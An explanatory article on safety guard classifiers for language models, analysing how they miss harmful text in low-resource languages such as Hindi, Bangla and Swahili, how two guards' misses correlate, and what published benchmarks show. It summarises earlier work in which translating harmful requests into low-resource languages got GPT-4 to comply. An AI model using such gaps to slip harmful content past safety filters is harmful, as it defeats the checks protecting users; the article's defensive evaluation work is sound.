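# Shared blind spots of guard models in low-resource languages and code-mixed text

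## Guard models, languages and written forms

A guard model is a classifier that screens what people send to a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and what the model sends back. It labels each text safe or unsafe, and the application using it then blocks the text or lets it through. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies, describes English as the main training language of guards such as Meta's Llama Guard. The filtering may therefore be weaker for people who write in other languages.

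An operator who distrusts one guard can use vendor mixing, which means running a second guard from another supplier on the same text and blocking whatever either one flags. The second guard is worth having only if it catches harmful texts that the first misses. Its value therefore depends largely on how often one guard catches a harmful message, in Bangla for example, when the other has missed it.

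### Before and after the answer

Guards work at two points. In prompt classification, the guard labels the user's message, and an unsafe label can block the message before the language model responds. In response classification, the guard labels the model's answer before it reaches the user. Both checks are necessary because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a model that suggests stealing one from a zoo.

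Llama Guard is a language model. Its input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The first word of its output is "safe" or "unsafe", and "unsafe" is followed by codes for the violated categories. Operators can use the probability of that first word as a score and raise or lower the threshold for blocking. Inan and colleagues made the guard by fine-tuning the smallest Llama 2 model on about three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled exchanges. All of that data was in English, as was most of Llama 2's original training text. Inan and colleagues did not guarantee adequate performance in other languages.

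Llama Guard is an open guard, meaning that Meta published its weights and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines, read its scores and train it further. WildGuard, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard are also open. WildGuard appeared in 2024 together with an English-only dataset, WildGuardMix. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) machine-translated that dataset into 16 other languages, added real conversations between people and chatbots, and trained their guard on the resulting 1.91 million examples. PolyGuard labels the prompt, the response, and whether the response is a refusal. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard with a middle label, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow and others wouldn't. One version of Qwen3Guard labels an answer piece by piece as the language model writes it.

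With a hosted service, the guard stays on the supplier's servers. The customer sends text and gets back scores or labels. OpenAI's Moderation, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Google's Model Armor and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails are of this type, and their outputs differ. In 2023, when Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with several hosted tools, OpenAI's service returned a probability for each of eleven categories, and Azure's returned a whole number from 0 to 6 for each of four. For services with a probability per category, they took the highest as the score of the whole text:

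score(text) = max over categories *c* of score(text, *c*)

A text thus counted as unsafe if any one category did, whether or not it was the right category.

Inan and colleagues wrote that, at that time, each hosted tool enforced a fixed policy and customers couldn't retrain it. Customers now have more control. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for instance, lets them define topics to block. According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the guard applies to calls that a customer makes to a language model through certain operations on AWS's platform.

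Language coverage in a hosted service can change from year to year and differ between settings of the same product. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages* (2024) announced support for Spanish and French in December 2024. Six months later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a Standard tier for up to 60 languages. The Classic tier covers only English, French and Spanish, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. Within the Standard tier, AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* separates languages that are "optimized and supported", such as Arabic and Vietnamese, from those that are only "supported", such as Urdu and Welsh, but gives no detection rate for either group.

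### Speakers, data and ways of writing

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, or little labelled data, for training, regardless of how many people speak it. Bangla, also known as Bengali, has roughly 250 million speakers. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, give 285 million, a figure from Wikipedia's article on the Bengali people. They class Bangla as low-resource because it makes up less than 0.1 percent of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages on which most language models train. They class languages that make up 0.1 to 1 percent as medium-resource and those above 1 percent as high-resource. Dutch is high-resource, though it has about a tenth as many speakers as Bangla.

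Papers differ in how they group languages by resource level. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, count Bangla as mid-resource and both Hindi and Arabic as high-resource, while Deng and colleagues count Hindi and Arabic as mid-resource. A result for "low-resource languages" in one paper may therefore concern languages that another paper groups differently, so it's safer to compare languages by name.

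A guard also needs texts labelled safe or unsafe, and these are scarce in much the same languages. PolyGuard's 17 languages include Czech and Swedish but not Bangla. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English make up 48.5 percent of its training samples. Thirteen named languages, which also don't include Bangla, account for over 94 percent. Test data are scarce too. Krasnodębska and colleagues classified the safety datasets in their review using a six-class scale of languages' digital resources. They found that 89.7 percent of the datasets included a language from the class with the most resources, while 7.7 percent included one from the class with the fewest.

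The same language can also reach a guard in several written forms. In Bangla script, "How are you?" is "আপনি কেমন আছেন?" Romanised text writes a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script, as when a Bangla speaker types "apni kemon achen?" on a phone. Romanised words often have no fixed spelling, so "kemon" may also be written as "kmon".

A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language with its own vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar. For example, "How are you?" addressed to a man is "kayfa haluk?" in Standard Arabic and "izzayyak?" in Egyptian Arabic.

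Code-mixed text combines two or more languages within a message. For example, "Kal office-e meeting ache, please deri koro na" mixes Bangla and English to say "there's a meeting at the office tomorrow, please don't be late". The Bangla is also romanised, so if a guard mislabelled such a message, the cause could be the mixture, the spelling or both. Suppliers often list the languages they support without specifying whether these forms are included. AWS's list specifies Latin script for Uzbek, but customers can't tell from a language name alone whether romanised messages are covered.

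### How to score a guard

Suppose a guard labels 200 messages, half of them unsafe, with these invented results:

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe message | 60 | 40 |
| Safe message | 10 | 90 |

Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the guard flags, here 60 percent. The miss rate is one minus recall, so 40 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of safe messages that the guard wrongly flags, 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe: 60 out of 70, or about 86 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

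F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to about 0.71 here. Many papers multiply it by 100 and print 71.

Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so they don't depend on the mix of safe and unsafe messages, but precision and F1 do. If the same guard receives 10,000 messages of which only 100 are unsafe, it still catches 60 of those but also flags 990 safe ones, and its precision drops from 86 percent to under 6. A guard can therefore have a good F1 on a test that is half harmful text and still raise many false alarms in ordinary use.

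A guard's F1 also depends on its threshold, the score above which its output counts as "unsafe". With a lower threshold, the guard in the table might flag 80 unsafe messages and 30 safe ones, which would raise its F1 to 0.76 but triple its false alarms. Qwen3Guard has a coarse version of this control. Its strict mode treats "controversial" texts as unsafe, and its loose mode treats them as safe. On ToxicChat, an English set of user prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another English set, strict mode does better, with 91.4 against 76.0. The averages in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* use whichever mode did better on each test. An operator has to pick a mode before the messages arrive, so those averages somewhat overstate how well the guard would do in use.

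AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every possible threshold, so it doesn't require choosing one. A perfect guard gets 1, and a guard with random scores gets roughly the share of unsafe texts in the test. Inan and colleagues used AUPRC for most of their comparisons but couldn't compute it for Azure, because its whole-number ratings weren't probabilities. AUPRC measures how well a guard ranks unsafe texts above safe ones. If a guard gave lower scores to everything in Bangla, harmful or not, its AUPRC there could stay fairly high while a threshold chosen on English let most of the harmful messages through.

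### The findings of 2023 and 2024

Research on this problem began by testing whether chat models refused harmful requests, and the early figures describe systems that have since been replaced. In 2023 Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to put 520 harmful English requests into twelve languages and sent them to GPT-4. It complied with under 1 percent of the English requests and 53 percent of the Zulu ones, and an attacker free to try each of four low-resource languages would have succeeded with 79 percent. Deng and colleagues built the MultiJail dataset by having native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers was 3.6 percent in the high-resource languages and 10.2 percent in the low-resource ones. In October 2024 Yang, Roth and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, tested four open guard models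 on seven datasets, some of which they had machine-translated. F1 was lower outside English in nearly every comparison. For one guard, Aegis-Defensive, F1 on the Aegis test fell from 85.0 in English to 66.7 in the low-resource group, Bangla and Swahili, where the guard also raised more false alarms. On a code-mixed version of MultiJail all four guards scored below their English results, but only Llama Guard 3 scored lower than it had on the ordinary non-English prompts.

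### The same languages or the same messages

The claim that guards from different suppliers lose recall in the same languages is easily confused with the claim that they miss the same messages.

Even the claim about languages needs more than a drop in F1, because false alarms lower F1 too. Aegis-Defensive's poor score in Bangla and Swahili may owe something to harmless prompts that it flagged. On XSafety, a dataset that contains only unsafe prompts according to Yang and colleagues, this guard actually did better outside English, with an F1 of 73.1 against 67.6. A test without safe texts has a precision of 1 by construction, so F1 converts directly into recall:

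recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

That works out at about 58 percent outside English and 51 percent in English. MultiJail also consists of harmful prompts, and if all of them count as unsafe, the same calculation gives all four guards lower recall outside English. The size of the drop varies widely. MD-Judge, a guard built on the French company Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, falls from about 86 percent to 23, while Llama Guard 3 falls only from 67 to 62. These conversions are rough because the non-English scores are averages over several languages. They support a shared loss of recall on MultiJail, but don't yet show that the guards are weak in the same languages.

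Even if the claim about languages were fully established, it would not show whether two guards miss the same prompts. Suppose each guard catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts in English and 60 of the same 100 in Bangla. Together they could miss anywhere from 0 to 40 of the Bangla prompts, depending on how many of their misses overlap. If both miss the same 40, the second guard adds nothing in Bangla.

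Guard models may share some blind spots because some were developed using older ones. Aegis-Defensive is a fine-tuned Llama Guard, and Kumar and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as one of the annotators that assigned harm categories to PolyGuard's training data. A gap in the older guard could therefore carry over to the newer one.

Differences in policy make blind spots less likely to be shared. In 2023 Azure's four categories covered hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, while Llama Guard's six also included illegal drugs and weapons. A guard may let a message through in every language because its policy has no rule against it, while another supplier's policy may have one. The scores reported by Inan and colleagues are consistent with this. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945 and OpenAI's service 0.764, but on OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service scored slightly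 higher, 0.856 to 0.847.

It is hard to guess from the guards' design how far these influences cancel out. Measuring this requires both guards' verdicts on each message, but Yang and colleagues report scores for each guard separately.

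## How to calculate what two guards miss together

If an operator blocks every message that either guard flags, a harmful message gets through only when both guards miss it. The share of harmful messages that both miss is the joint miss rate. The guards' separate miss rates give a range for this rate, but calculating it exactly also requires knowing how strongly their misses are correlated.

### The formula

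For every harmful message, give each guard a 1 if it lets the message through and a 0 if it flags it. The average of the first guard's scores is its miss rate, p1, and the average of the second guard's scores is p2. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both guards missed the message, so the average product is the joint miss rate. Covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, which means that

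joint miss rate = p1·p2 + covariance

Covariances are hard to compare from one pair of guards to another. Dividing by the two standard deviations turns the covariance into a correlation, ρ, which can't fall outside the range from −1 to 1. A score that equals 1 with frequency p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so

joint miss rate = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

If ρ is 0, the errors are independent, and the chance that both guards miss a message is the product of their miss rates. Two guards that each miss 40 of 100 harmful Bangla messages both miss 16 of them if ρ is 0, 22 if ρ is 0.25, and the same 40 if ρ is 1. When both guards have the same miss rate p, the chance that the second misses a message the first has missed is p + ρ(1−p). For these guards at a ρ of 0.25, that is 55 percent.

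*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) lists the "double-fault rate", the share of cases that two classifiers both get wrong, among the standard measures of diversity.

### What the separate rates rule out

Even if nobody has measured ρ, the joint miss rate has to lie within these limits:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p1, p2)

The upper limit holds because two guards can't both miss more messages than the better one misses alone. For the lower limit, suppose one guard misses 70 of 100 messages and the other misses 60. That makes 130 misses spread over 100 messages, so at least 30 messages get past both.

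The lower limit matters most where guards are weak. Two guards that each miss 70 percent of harmful messages in some language will together let through at least 40 percent, however different their designs. A third guard with the same miss rate could reduce that to 10 percent at best, because each guard flags only 30 of every 100 messages and three guards can't flag more than 90 between them. The general limits for three guards are

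max(0, p1 + p2 + p3 − 2) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p1, p2, p3)

Joint miss rates for each pair tighten these limits. Let p1 be the rate at which guard 1 misses and p12 the rate at which guards 1 and 2 both miss, with the other rates named the same way. The rate at which all three miss is at most the smallest of the pair rates. It is at least p12 + p13 − p1, and the same bound holds with guard 2 or guard 3 in place of guard 1. If each guard misses 40 of 100 messages and each pair misses 30 together, all three miss between 20 and 30, so testing the guards in pairs doesn't determine exactly how many messages all three will miss.

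The limits also restrict ρ, so a correlation can look reassuringly small. Suppose the first guard misses 10 percent of harmful messages and the second misses 70 percent. The joint miss rate can't exceed 10 percent, so ρ can't exceed about 0.22. At that value, the second guard misses everything the first one misses, so it adds no protection. Publishing the joint miss rate is safer than publishing ρ alone.

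### Why separately built systems fail on the same inputs

Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s with software for aircraft and other critical systems. They used N-version programming, in which several teams each wrote a program for the same task and the system took a majority vote among the outputs. If the programs failed independently, a few mediocre ones could make a very reliable system.

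Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that is too optimistic even when the teams have no influence on each other. They imagined the whole population of programs that people might write for a task and defined θ(x) as the proportion that fail on input x. A high θ(x) means a difficult input. Two programs picked independently from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

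E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average over inputs and Var for the variance. The first term on the right is what multiplying the average failure rates would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. In any other case the programs fail together more often than multiplication predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half of the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The probability is higher because both coins respond to the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

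The gap between the multiplied rate and the true joint failure rate is much wider when most inputs are easy and a few are hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five inputs, one of which makes up 99 percent of use and never causes a failure. The average program fails 0.58 percent of the time. Multiplying that rate by itself gives a joint failure rate of 0.0034 percent for two programs, but the correct figure is 0.37 percent, roughly 110 times as high. Harmful traffic follows a similar pattern when it is mostly English, with a small share in languages that guards handle badly.

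For guards, θ(x) would be the share of guards that miss message x. The argument holds as long as some messages are harder than others for guards in general, even if the guards have no common ancestor or common training data.

But guards may not all find the same messages hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

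E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

This covariance can be negative. Suppose guard A misses 70 percent of harmful messages in Bangla and 10 percent in Swahili, guard B does the reverse, and harmful traffic is half Bangla and half Swahili. Each guard misses 40 percent overall. If their errors are independent within each language, they jointly miss only 7 percent, less than half of the 16 percent obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. So an operator would want a second guard that is strong where the first is weak. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They also point out that these models describe averages over programs that people might have written, so an operator still needs to measure the two particular guards in use.

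Knight and Leveson published the best-known experiment on this question in 1986. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 27 separately developed versions of a program were run on a million test cases, and simultaneous failures were clearly more common than they would have been if the versions failed independently. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The data also gave some support for redundancy, since systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some three-version systems did worse than some single programs.

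### Measured correlations among language models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ for language models that act as judges, meaning they grade or label text. Nine models from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and labeled whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and the correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs of models. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

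Kohli also checked whether difficulty could explain the overlap. He shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of disagreement among human annotators, and the average correlation dropped to 0.06. Most of the overlap therefore came from something other than difficulty for humans. Eckhardt and Lee's argument concerns difficulty for the models, which isn't quite the same, since an item can be easy for people and hard for almost every model. A Bangla message in Latin letters might well be such an item.

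*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found lower correlations, averaging 0.21, among ten open-weight judges that compared pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set for models that rate answers. Judges from different model families still shared some errors. If two guards each missed 40 percent of harmful messages, both would miss about 21 percent of messages at a correlation of 0.21 and about 25 percent at 0.39, compared with 16 percent if their errors were independent. These figures are only illustrations, because neither paper measured guards on harmful messages.

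*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time. Random choice would give 33 percent. The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't a joint miss rate. It also has no direct counterpart for guards with two labels, because two guards that both mislabel a harmful message must both have called it safe. The paper's more useful finding here is that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Replacing two old guards with two better ones may therefore lower both miss rates but raise ρ.

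Some pairs of models share fewer wrong answers than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models generate text by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. On ten other benchmarks, the chance-corrected overlap in wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the most different. Coming from different suppliers is weak evidence that two models generate text differently. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) notes that models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods.

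### An example with two languages

Differences between languages can create a correlation on their own. Suppose that 90 percent of harmful traffic is in English, where each of two guards misses 10 percent, and the other 10 percent is in a language where each misses 70 percent. Suppose also that within each language their errors are independent. These invented rates give the following counts for 1,000 harmful messages:

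| | English | Weak language | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the first guard | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Missed by the second guard | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Missed by both guards | 9 | 49 | 58 |
| Share of the first guard's misses that the second catches | 90% | 30% | 64% |

Each guard misses 16 percent of harmful messages overall. Assuming the misses are independent, the expected joint miss rate is 0.16 × 0.16, or about 2.6 percent. The true rate is 5.8 percent, more than twice as high. The weak language supplies a tenth of the harmful messages but about 84 percent of the joint misses.

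Pooling the two languages gives a ρ of 0.24, although ρ is zero within each language. The correlation arises entirely because both guards miss more messages in the weak language. Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives the same joint miss rate. The variance of the miss rate across messages is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.1)² = 0.0324, and adding the square of the average miss rate gives 0.0256 + 0.0324 = 0.058.

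The pooled correlation also depends on the mix of languages in the test. If the harmful messages were split evenly between the two languages, the same two guards would have a ρ of 0.375 and a joint miss rate of 25 percent. A figure from a multilingual benchmark therefore doesn't apply to a service with a different mix of users. The pooled 64 percent in the table is just as misleading, because it is too low for English and more than double the figure for the weak language. So joint misses need to be reported separately for each language.

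### Weak in the same language or on the same messages

Littlewood and colleagues divide inputs into classes and split the covariance into two parts. With languages as the classes, the formula becomes

joint miss rate = p1·p2 + between-language covariance + within-language covariance

The between-language part is positive when both guards tend to have high miss rates in the same languages. The within-language part is positive when the guards tend to miss the same messages within a language. In the example above, the between-language part is 0.0324 and the within-language part is zero.

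A table of each guard's miss rates by language is not enough to calculate the joint miss rate, which also depends on how many messages both guards miss. If the separate miss rates stay the same but both guards miss the same 70 messages in the weak language, the second guard catches none of the first one's misses there, and the joint miss rate over all traffic rises to 7.9 percent. If their misses overlap as little as possible, they share 40, so the second guard catches 30 of the first one's 70 misses and the joint miss rate falls to 4.9 percent.

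Littlewood and colleagues expect the within-class part to be positive in most cases, because inputs of one kind tend to pose similar problems to both designers. The same reasoning applies to guards, since messages in one language still differ in script, spelling, slang and how openly they express harm. Multiplying the two guards' miss rates separately for each language gives 49 percent for the weak language here. This is better than multiplying the pooled rates, but the resulting estimate of how often both guards miss the same message is probably still too low.

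To measure the overlap in each language, a tester needs to count the harmful messages that both guards flag, that only the first flags, that only the second flags, and that neither flags. The share that neither flags is the joint miss rate, and small test sets estimate it imprecisely. With 315 harmful prompts in a language, as in MultiJail, a measured joint miss rate of 49 percent would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, even if the prompts were a random sample of real traffic.

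### What a second guard does to false alarms

If any guard can block a message, adding one can never lower the false-positive rate. Write f1 and f2 for the two guards' false-positive rates and f12 for the share of safe messages that both wrongly flag. Then

combined false-positive rate = f1 + f2 − f12

Subtracting f12 avoids counting a safe message twice when both guards flag it. The combined rate is at least the larger of f1 and f2 and at most f1 + f2, or 100 percent if that sum is larger. If the guards' errors are independent, f12 is f1·f2. If they aren't, the joint-miss formula gives f12, with false-positive rates in place of miss rates and ρ measured on safe messages, which may differ from the ρ on harmful ones.

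In a set of 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, the guard in the earlier scoring example catches 60 harmful messages and raises 990 false alarms. Adding a second guard with the same rates and independent errors would stop 24 more harmful messages, for a total of 84, and block 891 more harmless ones, for a total of 1,881. If the two guards missed the same harmful messages but flagged entirely different harmless ones, the second guard would catch no additional harmful messages and add 990 false alarms.

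False alarms can also be concentrated in a language the guards handle poorly. If each guard wrongly flags 5 percent of safe messages in English and 20 percent in another language, and their errors are independent, a system that blocks any message flagged by either guard will block about 10 percent of safe messages in English and 36 percent in the other language. A third guard with the same error rates, also independent, would raise these figures to 14 and 49 percent.

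## Tests across South Asian, African and other languages

Papers that compare guards in many languages often use the same two test sets, PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX. Kumar and colleagues published PolyGuardPrompts together with their guard. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes it as a mixture of translations from WildGuardMix and natural multilingual conversations. PolyGuardPrompts has 1,709 conversations with a labelled answer, each in 17 languages: English, ten other European languages, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Hindi. Hindi is the only South Asian language, and none are from sub-Saharan Africa.

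RTP-LX tests whether a guard model recognises toxic remarks, such as insults, slurs and attacks on people's identity, in 28 languages. It is based on RealToxicityPrompts, an English dataset.

### Misses and false alarms on the two sets

*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a guard from the Chinese company Ant Group, reports tests of a range of guards on the prompts in both sets. Llama Guard 3 caught 58 percent of the unsafe prompts in PolyGuardPrompts and 29 percent of those in RTP-LX. WildGuard caught 64 and 39 percent, and Google's ShieldGemma-9B caught 34 and 27 percent. All three had precision above 90 percent on both sets.

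Precision alone doesn't give the false-positive rate. Bai and colleagues report accuracy too, meaning the share of all prompts that a guard labels correctly, and the three figures together are enough to work out the false-positive rate. Write A for accuracy, P for precision, R for recall and u for the unsafe share of the test. A guard's mistakes are the unsafe prompts it misses plus the safe ones it flags, so

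1 − A = u(1 − R) + u·R(1 − P)/P

Solving for u and dividing the last term by the safe share, 1 − u, gives the false-positive rate. For Llama Guard 3 on RTP-LX, A is 0.457, P is 0.955 and R is 0.294, so u is about 0.75 and the false-positive rate is about 4 percent. The other guards' figures give the same u, as they should. For PolyGuardPrompts, u is about 0.43. The table shows published recall and the false-positive rates calculated this way, as percentages.

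| Guard | Recall, PolyGuardPrompts | False positives, PolyGuardPrompts | Recall, RTP-LX | False positives, RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 34 | 2 | 27 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58 | 2 | 29 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 64 | 2 | 39 | 3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose mode | 75 | 3 | 35 | 3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 87 | 9 | 83 | 29 |
| Granite Guardian | 79 | 15 | 93 | 61 |
| SingGuard-8B | 89 | 10 | 86 | 19 |

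Guards from different suppliers can make opposite errors on the same texts. On RTP-LX, Llama Guard 3 lets most toxic prompts through and rarely flags a safe one, while IBM's Granite Guardian catches nearly all the toxic prompts but wrongly flags most of the safe ones. An operator who ran both and blocked any prompt that either flagged would catch most of the toxic prompts that Llama Guard 3 misses, but would also block at least 61 percent of the safe prompts. Ordinary messages would probably trigger fewer false alarms than the safe prompts in RTP-LX, which is a collection about toxicity. Granite Guardian's false alarm rate on PolyGuardPrompts is 15 percent.

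### The same prompts in English

A low average over 17 languages could simply mean that a guard is poor everywhere, so it needs an English figure beside it. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, gives F1 for 13 guards on both the English WildGuard test and the prompts of PolyGuardPrompts. Since PolyGuardPrompts is largely a translation of WildGuard's data, the comparison comes close to keeping the messages the same. All 13 guards scored lower on the multilingual set. These are nine of them:

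| Guard | F1 in English | F1 over 17 languages | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 80.7 | 57.5 | 23.2 |
| WildGuard | 87.4 | 74.7 | 12.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 71.5 | 62.4 | 9.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 52.9 | 47.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 73.8 | 68.5 | 5.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 85.9 | 82.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 88.5 | 86.6 | 1.9 |
| PolyGuard | 87.6 | 86.0 | 1.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 86.6 | 85.8 | 0.8 |

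Every guard is weaker outside English, but the size of the gap varies so much that this general finding is a poor basis for choosing one. Replacing Nemotron Guard V2 with PolyGuard would remove most of the gap, at least as this test measures it.

Guard models show a similar pattern when they classify answers. Lenin and colleagues collected published F1 scores on the answers in the WildGuard test and in PolyGuardPrompts. The share of unsafe answers is almost the same in both, at 16.7 and 16.6 percent. WildGuard's score falls from 75.4 in English to 63.5 across the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, and Llama Guard 4's score falls from 66.4 to 53.4. The score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard falls only from 78.9 to 77.6.

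For several guards, the lower F1 comes mainly from missed unsafe prompts. Recall must be at least F1/(2 − F1), the value it would have with no false alarms. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, WildGuard has an F1 of 0.887 on the English set, so it must catch at least 80 percent of the unsafe prompts there, compared with 64 percent measured over all 17 languages. The English minimum for ShieldGemma-9B is 43 percent, compared with 34 percent measured over all the languages, and for Llama Guard 3 it is 62 percent, compared with 58. The real gaps are probably larger, because the English figures are minimums and the 17-language averages include English.

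Granite Guardian is an exception, with Bai and colleagues reporting an F1 of 0.69 on the English set and 0.80 over the 17 languages. Translation is unlikely to make harmful prompts that much easier to recognise, so a difference in how they ran the two tests may explain the gap.

### Narrow policies and toxic language

The much lower recall on RTP-LX is harder to interpret. A guard may miss an insult in Polish because it processes Polish poorly or because its policy has no rule against the insult.

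Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", can partly separate these cases. On RTP-LX, switching from loose mode to strict, which counts that label as unsafe, raises the 8-billion-parameter model's recall from 35 to 83 percent. The guard labels about three quarters of the toxic prompts it misses in loose mode "controversial" and the rest safe. On PolyGuardPrompts, the switch adds only 12 points.

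Most of Qwen3Guard's loose-mode misses on RTP-LX therefore reflect where its developers drew the line between unsafe and controversial. Bai and colleagues put more weight on language, describing several guards as reaching high precision by flagging too little outside English. That may be right for PolyGuardPrompts, which has English scores for comparison, but the RTP-LX averages don't show it. Llama Guard 3 has no middle label, so its 71 percent of misses can't be divided this way. To judge the effect of language, a tester would need to compare its recall on the English part of RTP-LX with its recall in each other language.

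Lenin and colleagues left RTP-LX out of their evaluation because their policy treats an answer that is rude but gives no harmful help as safe. If their guard let such an answer through in Hindi, it would be working as intended.

### Hindi, Thai and English

Averages over 17 languages can also hide a large failure in one of them. Lenin and colleagues give results by language group for HaloGuard 2.0-Poly, a small guard from the company Astroware AI that checks answers while a language model is still writing them. They trained it on answers in all 17 languages. On the answers in PolyGuardPrompts it had these error rates, in percent:

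| Language or group | Miss rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6 | 4.7 | 87.1 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8 | 5.2 | 85.5 |
| Arabic | 7.4 | 6.2 | 82.7 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5 | 6.0 | 83.1 |
| Thai | 12.0 | 10.0 | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 22.2 | 12.8 | 64.2 |

The conversations are the same in each language, with about 284 unsafe answers per language. The guard missed about 63 of these in Hindi and 13 in English. The Hindi rate has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain the difference.

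False alarms also rise in Hindi. Of roughly 400 Hindi answers that the guard flagged, about 180 were safe. Moving the threshold would lower one Hindi error rate but raise the other, so it couldn't bring both down to the English level. The guard is worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones in Hindi than in English, even though Hindi was one of its training languages.

These rates may still be too favourable. After the first round of training, the guard missed an average of 31.7 percent of unsafe answers across the 17 languages. Lenin and colleagues then generated new training examples from its failures on the benchmark and trained it further, which reduced the average to 7.5 percent. The new examples targeted the guard's weak points on the benchmark, though they weren't copies of the test items, so an operator can't count on the same improvement for messages the developers never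 examined.

The table also describes a single guard, and the averages for other suppliers' guards can't show whether they are weakest in Hindi too.

### Bangla and Swahili

MultiJail's languages include both Bangla and Swahili. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, ran 11 existing guards on it. If every prompt counts as unsafe, the F1 scores convert to these approximate recall figures:

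| Guard | F1 on MultiJail | Approximate recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.57 | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.63 | 46% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 0.66 | 49% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.77 | 63% |
| PolyGuard | 0.78 | 64% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.80 | 67% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 0.85 | 74% |

The best of the 11 guards missed about a quarter of the prompts, and OpenAI's hosted service missed about half. These results are pooled across languages, so they don't show how recall in Swahili compares with recall in languages with far more training data, such as Chinese and Italian.

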